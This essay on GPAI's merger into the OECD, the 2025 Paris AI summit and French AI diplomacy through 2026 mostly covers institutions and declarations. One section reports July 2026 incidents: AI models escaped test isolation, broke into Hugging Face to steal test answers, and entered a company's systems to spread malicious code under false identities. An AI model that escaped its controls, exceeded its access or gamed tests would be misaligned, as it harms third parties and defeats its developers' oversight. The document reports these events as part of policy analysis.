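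The best evidence against the charge that GPAI produced little comes from CEIMIA, which counted 50 outputs from 28 projects by March 2024 and reported a year later that more than 60 organisations had tested or adopted its results. However, these are CEIMIA's own counts, and most of them don't measure effects on policy. The charge that GPAI had little influence on governments looks fair.

The OECD had much more influence with similar work. While GPAI was sorting out its role, the OECD's separate expert network helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking incidents. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a definition very close to the OECD's. When it announced the hosting arrangement, the OECD (2020) had argued that the two would complement each other, with GPAI's technical work providing evidence for OECD policy analysis. GPAI also invited the OECD into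 every working group to avoid duplication. Some duplication evidently remained, because members later gave reducing it as a reason to merge.

GPAI responded to China's absence by saying that any country could apply, but applicants had to share the values in the OECD's AI Principles, show that they promoted AI grounded in human rights, and win a two-thirds vote. Brookings argues that small groups of like-minded countries are worth having because they move faster and avoid diluted recommendations. That is a reasonable defence of a group that develops practical tools, but GPAI was not noticeably fast.

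### The merger of July 2024

GPAI had to decide who would run its secretariat because the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD, under which the OECD hosted it, was due to end in December 2023. Negotiations on a replacement failed, according to a concept note that GPAI (2024) prepared for its members, so the agreement was extended to 30 June 2024. A working group of 18 members proposed two options: a secretariat outside the OECD, or a joint partnership with it. In March the Executive Council chose the OECD. It approved the final plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object, with silence counting as consent.

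The stated aims of the merger were to combine the strengths of the two programmes, include more countries, and cut costs and duplication. In their New Delhi declaration of 3–4 July (GPAI, 2024), ministers recalled their December 2023 commitment to GPAI's "unique and independent identity" and announced its integration with the OECD. The plan keeps GPAI's name and its equal treatment of members outside the OECD, but appears to leave it little independence.

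| | Before the merger | Under the 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries and the EU | 44 countries and the EU |
| Decisions | Two-thirds majority if a member objected | Consensus |
| Annual fee | €54,000 each | €20,000 for countries that do not already contribute to the OECD's budget |
| Experts | Half the votes on the Steering Committee | Observers, with no vote |
| Main publications | Project leads approve the text | The OECD secretariat drafts the text and governments approve it |
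| Centres | Support the working groups | Sit on an advisory Steering Group and may run their own affiliated projects |

The sudden growth in membership came from the merger, which automatically brought in 16 countries that already belonged to the OECD. The OECD gained six partners from outside its own membership: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

The more important change is that governments, rather than GPAI's experts, now have the final say on its reports. This makes GPAI more like the IPCC in one respect, but scientists write the IPCC's drafts, while OECD officials write GPAI's in consultation with experts. Experts who want more freedom can publish under a separate "affiliated" brand after giving members three weeks to comment, but they can't use the partnership's budget.

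France and Canada lost their special position as parties to the hosting agreement, but they kept and still fund their centres. Inria, CEIMIA and NICT now form a network that takes projects from a workshop through research and implementation to training. The centres are now freer to experiment, but they are also further from the governments they hope to influence.

### The partnership in late 2026

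Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026, and the OECD now counts 46 member countries, plus the EU. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* puts the combined expert community at over 500. New members still have to show that they promote AI grounded in human rights, though Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that this condition is applied fairly loosely. Since admission now requires consensus, any existing member could block China from joining.

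Ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, on the margins of India's AI summit. GPAI's (2026) summary of the meeting lists projects including tracking national AI policies, gathering data on computing capacity and investment, and building a policy toolkit for non-member countries. GPAI also wants to widen participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which AI developers voluntarily describe how they manage risks. In *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD began publishing its analysis of submissions to the framework's second version.

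The merged programme is busier and more stable than GPAI's own was, but it is mostly the OECD's. For example, the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) in its own series of AI papers and tagged it with GPAI's name. The paper draws on interviews with organisations that develop or use AI agents.

Experts can still write more freely on the website that the OECD and GPAI share. In an OECD post of 4 December 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé discussed how governments should respond after AI agents escaped their testing environments. They cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that began outside GPAI, on the gaps in what scientists know about AI's risks.

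## The 2025 Paris summit and French AI diplomacy up to December 2026

By the time GPAI merged with the OECD's programme, heads of government were discussing AI mainly at a new series of summits. The UK held the first, on the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. France offered to host the next full summit, and South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller, partly virtual one in between. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the French developer Mistral, promised that before the French summit they would publish their rules for managing severe risks.

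In March 2024 a commission advising the French government observed that "discourses based on existential risks" had prevailed in Britain, while France had acknowledged the risks but also stressed AI's benefits. The commission thought other countries could unite around France's position, and that France could act as a "point of equilibrium" between the United States and China.

### A world organisation for AI

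The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, co-chaired the French Artificial Intelligence Commission. Its members included Cédric O, who as a minister had presented the plans for the International Panel on AI, and staff of Google, Meta and Mistral. The commission's report, *Our AI* (2024), states that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". It treats cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of technology in a few hands as greater concerns.

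The French Artificial Intelligence Commission credited GPAI with expertise, but counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI and judged that none had the resources or legitimacy to govern it. It therefore recommended that countries use the French summit to found a World AI Organization by treaty. The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, assess the state of knowledge as the IPCC does for climate, and choose priorities for projects of global interest.

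States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and individuals from research, non-profits, companies and local territories would hold the other half. The two halves would share the costs equally. A largely autonomous body could handle standards and audits. The commission had considered the model used in aviation, where airlines and states have separate organisations, but thought a few AI companies would have too much weight in a body of their own.

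This went much further than anything Villani had proposed, and it was never very likely to happen. Governments rarely give private individuals half the votes in a body that can bind them, and the commission wanted to lay the foundations within about a year. It was also unclear who would join. In the executive summary, "a coalition of like-minded countries" sets up the organisation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of France as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. The commission budgeted €300 million over five years for the whole diplomatic effort, about 1 per cent of its €27 billion plan.

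The commission's smaller proposals included an international fund that would spend about €500 million a year on public-interest AI, such as free and open services and independent research. The fund would be separate from the World AI Organization so that the people setting standards did not also hand out grants. Under a "1% AI" scheme, anyone investing heavily in computing power would give 1 per cent of it to developing countries. The commission also wanted an international study of AI's effects on work, and it wanted countries to evaluate AI systems in more similar ways.

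Macron made Bouverot his special envoy for the summit, so the commission's ideas had a well-placed advocate. Even so, the summit did not establish the World AI Organization. A working group on governance, with representatives of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, met for seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, says the group tried to find points of consensus and map what AI governance needed, which is useful preparation for an institution but far short of a treaty.

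### The summit of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, compared with representatives of 29 governments and a handful of companies at Bletchley. The organisers divided the programme into public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was one of several topics and fell mostly under trust.

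The wider agenda brought in people whom Bletchley had largely left out. Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI, warned that AI-driven productivity gains could increase inequality. Bouverot called AI's environmental trajectory unsustainable. In remarks published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that AI's power "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing countries were being left out. The event had many initiatives on display and no treaty to negotiate, and it looked rather like the AI version of COP 21 that Villani had suggested.

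Macron also used the summit to attract investment. He told investors that France's nuclear power could supply their data centres, and called on the EU to simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". This was quite a change from 2018, when he had offered regulation as Europe's alternative to the Californian and Chinese models.

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories, has six priorities:

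- access to AI
- openness and safety
- innovation without market concentration
- work
- sustainability
- international cooperation

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the summit statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. In it, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. The statement does not mention that several of the companies that made commitments in Seoul had missed their deadline for publishing safety rules.

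The United States and the UK refused to sign the summit declaration. The British government said the text did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or deal adequately with national security. The Americans gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a promising industry, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. In effect, the UK wanted a more demanding text and the United States probably wanted a weaker one, so it would have been hard to satisfy both.

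### Money and initiatives

Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI, is the initiative that most clearly follows the 2024 commission's proposals. Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, had sat on the commission. The foundation launched with $400 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, or $500 million a year, close to the annual budget the commission had suggested. The initial $400 million was less than one year of that budget, though, so Current AI would come close to the commission's proposal only if it raised the rest.

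France also launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN's environment agency (UNEP) and its telecommunications agency. Its first supporters were 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 technology companies, including Nvidia and the French electricity company EDF. UNEP presents the coalition as a place for dialogue and joint projects across the industry, and members did not accept any limit on energy use.

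Macron announced nearly €110 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France, including an expected €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data centre campus and €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, a €200 billion programme that included €20 billion for four very large computing centres. Her €200 billion total also included the €150 billion that a coalition of more than 60 European companies promised over five years.

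The investment pledges were spread over several years. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia announced plans for a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, due to begin operating in 2028. This made the Emirati pledge more credible, but most of the spending still lay ahead.

Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, said at the summit that the energy observatory would open on 10 April, Climate Action reported. It opened on schedule, soon after the summit. The agency estimated that data centres had used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption would roughly double by 2030. The observatory gave governments information they had asked for and was among the summit's more solid results.

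Other items had more limited results. The commission's study of employment became a promise of a "network of Observatories" on work. The statement does not mention the 1 per cent scheme, though it offers developing countries help in general terms.

### The complaint about safety

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to match the combined abilities of a country of exceptionally capable people, possibly by 2026 or 2027, and wanted governments to address the risks more urgently. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had chaired a scientific report on AI safety for the summit, made much the same criticism. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, was also disappointed.

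Bouverot had given reporters the organisers' answer a few days before the summit. She said the organisers did not want to talk only about risks, because the opportunities were real as well. France could also point to INESIA, a new national institute for evaluating AI, announced at the end of January. INESIA linked existing public bodies rather than creating a new one, in keeping with the 2024 commission's warning against concentrating oversight in a single French "AI Safety Office".

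The organisers' defence has some merit. A summit on safety alone would have offered little to countries whose main problem was getting access to AI at all, and the 2025 statement had twice as many signatories as the Bletchley one. But nobody was asking France to talk only about risks. The critics were right that Paris did very little to build on Bletchley's shared acknowledgement of severe dangers or the company commitments made at Seoul. Nineteen months later, France's foreign minister was making some of their arguments.

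### Two successors to the "IPCC of AI"

The scientific assessment that Macron had wanted in 2018 eventually came out of the Bletchley summit, where governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, who had earlier co-chaired GPAI's working group on responsible AI, led the report. An interim version appeared before the Seoul meeting. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026.

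The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came out of the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024. In Paris the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to create the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

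| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | About 100 experts under Bengio, with a secretariat provided by the UK | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| What does it cover? | The capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage those risks | The opportunities, risks and effects of AI of all kinds, except military uses |
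| What is the governments' role? | About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers, but the writers control the text | The General Assembly appoints the members, and governments discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue |
| Does it recommend policy? | No | No |
| What was France's part? | It nominated an adviser and hosted the summit for which the first full edition was written | It backed the panel in the Paris statement, with 57 other countries |

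The UN panel is closer to what Macron described in 2018, because nearly every country belongs to the UN and the panel covers the whole subject. The safety report is narrower but much faster, which matters because a model can be obsolete within a year. Governments do not approve the text of either line by line, as they do for the IPCC. France had called for such a body five years before Bletchley, but it supported both efforts without leading either.

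### Delhi and Évian

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Its focus moved further towards development and access to AI, and the United States and the UK both endorsed its non-binding declaration. Macron attended and used the trip to argue for protecting children online, which he made a priority of France's 2026 presidency of the G7. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reported that in November he called for a ban on AI that endangers children, the day before the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, was due to adopt a charter on the subject.

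France also put AI on the agenda of its G7 summit at Évian in June, but its diplomacy on the most advanced models became much more active only after the summit, because of events in July.

### The incidents and the Security Council

In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote that between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the barriers meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. He also wrote that versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code using false identities.

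Barrot added that the Claude models were not supposed to have internet access, but that was not true in every case. The test in which a Claude model submitted malicious code ran with internet access on, according to Anthropic's October 2026 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. This error does not affect his main point. Models had acted outside the limits their developers intended, and he thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every case.

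France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI before, but France brought in Sam Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways to verify compliance.

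The governments disagreed more. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua's Chinese-language account (Shang and Tan, 2026), sets out their positions. Barrot argued that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and called for common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, who had brought the United States into GPAI in 2020 and was again representing it, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador asked for equal attention to development and security. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to be between governments. Russia would therefore have objected to a World AI Organization that gave half its seats to non-state members, and the United States would have objected to one with binding standards.

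Two days later Macron, speaking alongside Pope Leo XIV in Paris, called for an "international organisation" for AI, as Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) reported. His call revived the 2024 commission's central idea, which France had not managed to bring to its own summit.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and secured a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the full text and lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), an early news report, gave six countries and ten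 companies, so the list may not yet have been final.

The declaration is far more specific about the dangers of AI than the 2025 statement. It names cyberattacks, "loss of control", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to share warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

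Developers made their firmest promise on shutdown, committing to mechanisms that can stop a model's operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This would matter in cases like those of July, when developers were still testing the models internally. The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Companies will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that already allows little outside testing could probably continue to do so.

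CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, two companies can run the same evaluation, get the same alarming result and reach opposite decisions about whether to continue. The declaration also has no body to check compliance, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The declaration's value depends mainly on whether the promised framework and shared results appear, and a month later it was too early to tell.

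Six of the nine states had also signed the February 2025 statement, and Bahrain, Sierra Leone and the UK were new. The UK had found the earlier text too weak on security. After signing this one, it said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). China and India, which had signed the 2025 statement, did not sign the new one. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States again did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. France accepted a much smaller group of signatories in exchange for a stronger text.

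### Between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries did not need France to bring them together, a role it had spent two years claiming it could play. A direct channel still helps France's stated aims, since no agreement on advanced AI can achieve much without both countries, but it reduces the diplomatic role that the 2024 commission had imagined.

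Villani has recently focused more on this rivalry than on the institutions meant to contain it. In Off Investigation's *L'IA, champ de bataille entre la Chine et les Etats-Unis* (2026), published two days before the Security Council meeting, he said that China and the United States had built enormous political and economic systems around AI. He described Chinese companies under orders to use AI to raise productivity by 30 per cent, and Silicon Valley staff working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

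In July he had told the magazine that published Regards' *L'IA rend fou* that AI could act like an arms race, with everyone spending more on the same tools just to keep their place. His example was cybersecurity, where AI strengthens both attackers and defenders. He was explaining why productivity gains might disappoint, but the same reasoning is a good argument for international limits, since no competitor can safely slow down alone.

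He also insisted that a program is only a formula, which "wants nothing, seeks nothing, desires nothing". He had been similarly impatient in 2018 with talk of all-powerful machines. But this doesn't answer Barrot's worry, because a model that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers does the same damage whether or not it wants anything.

France's latest moves have aimed to build Europe's own AI capacity. On 2 December 2026, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative to advance European research on "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Europe controls. The next day, Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l'Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l'IA* (2026) reported that Macron was urging Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China.
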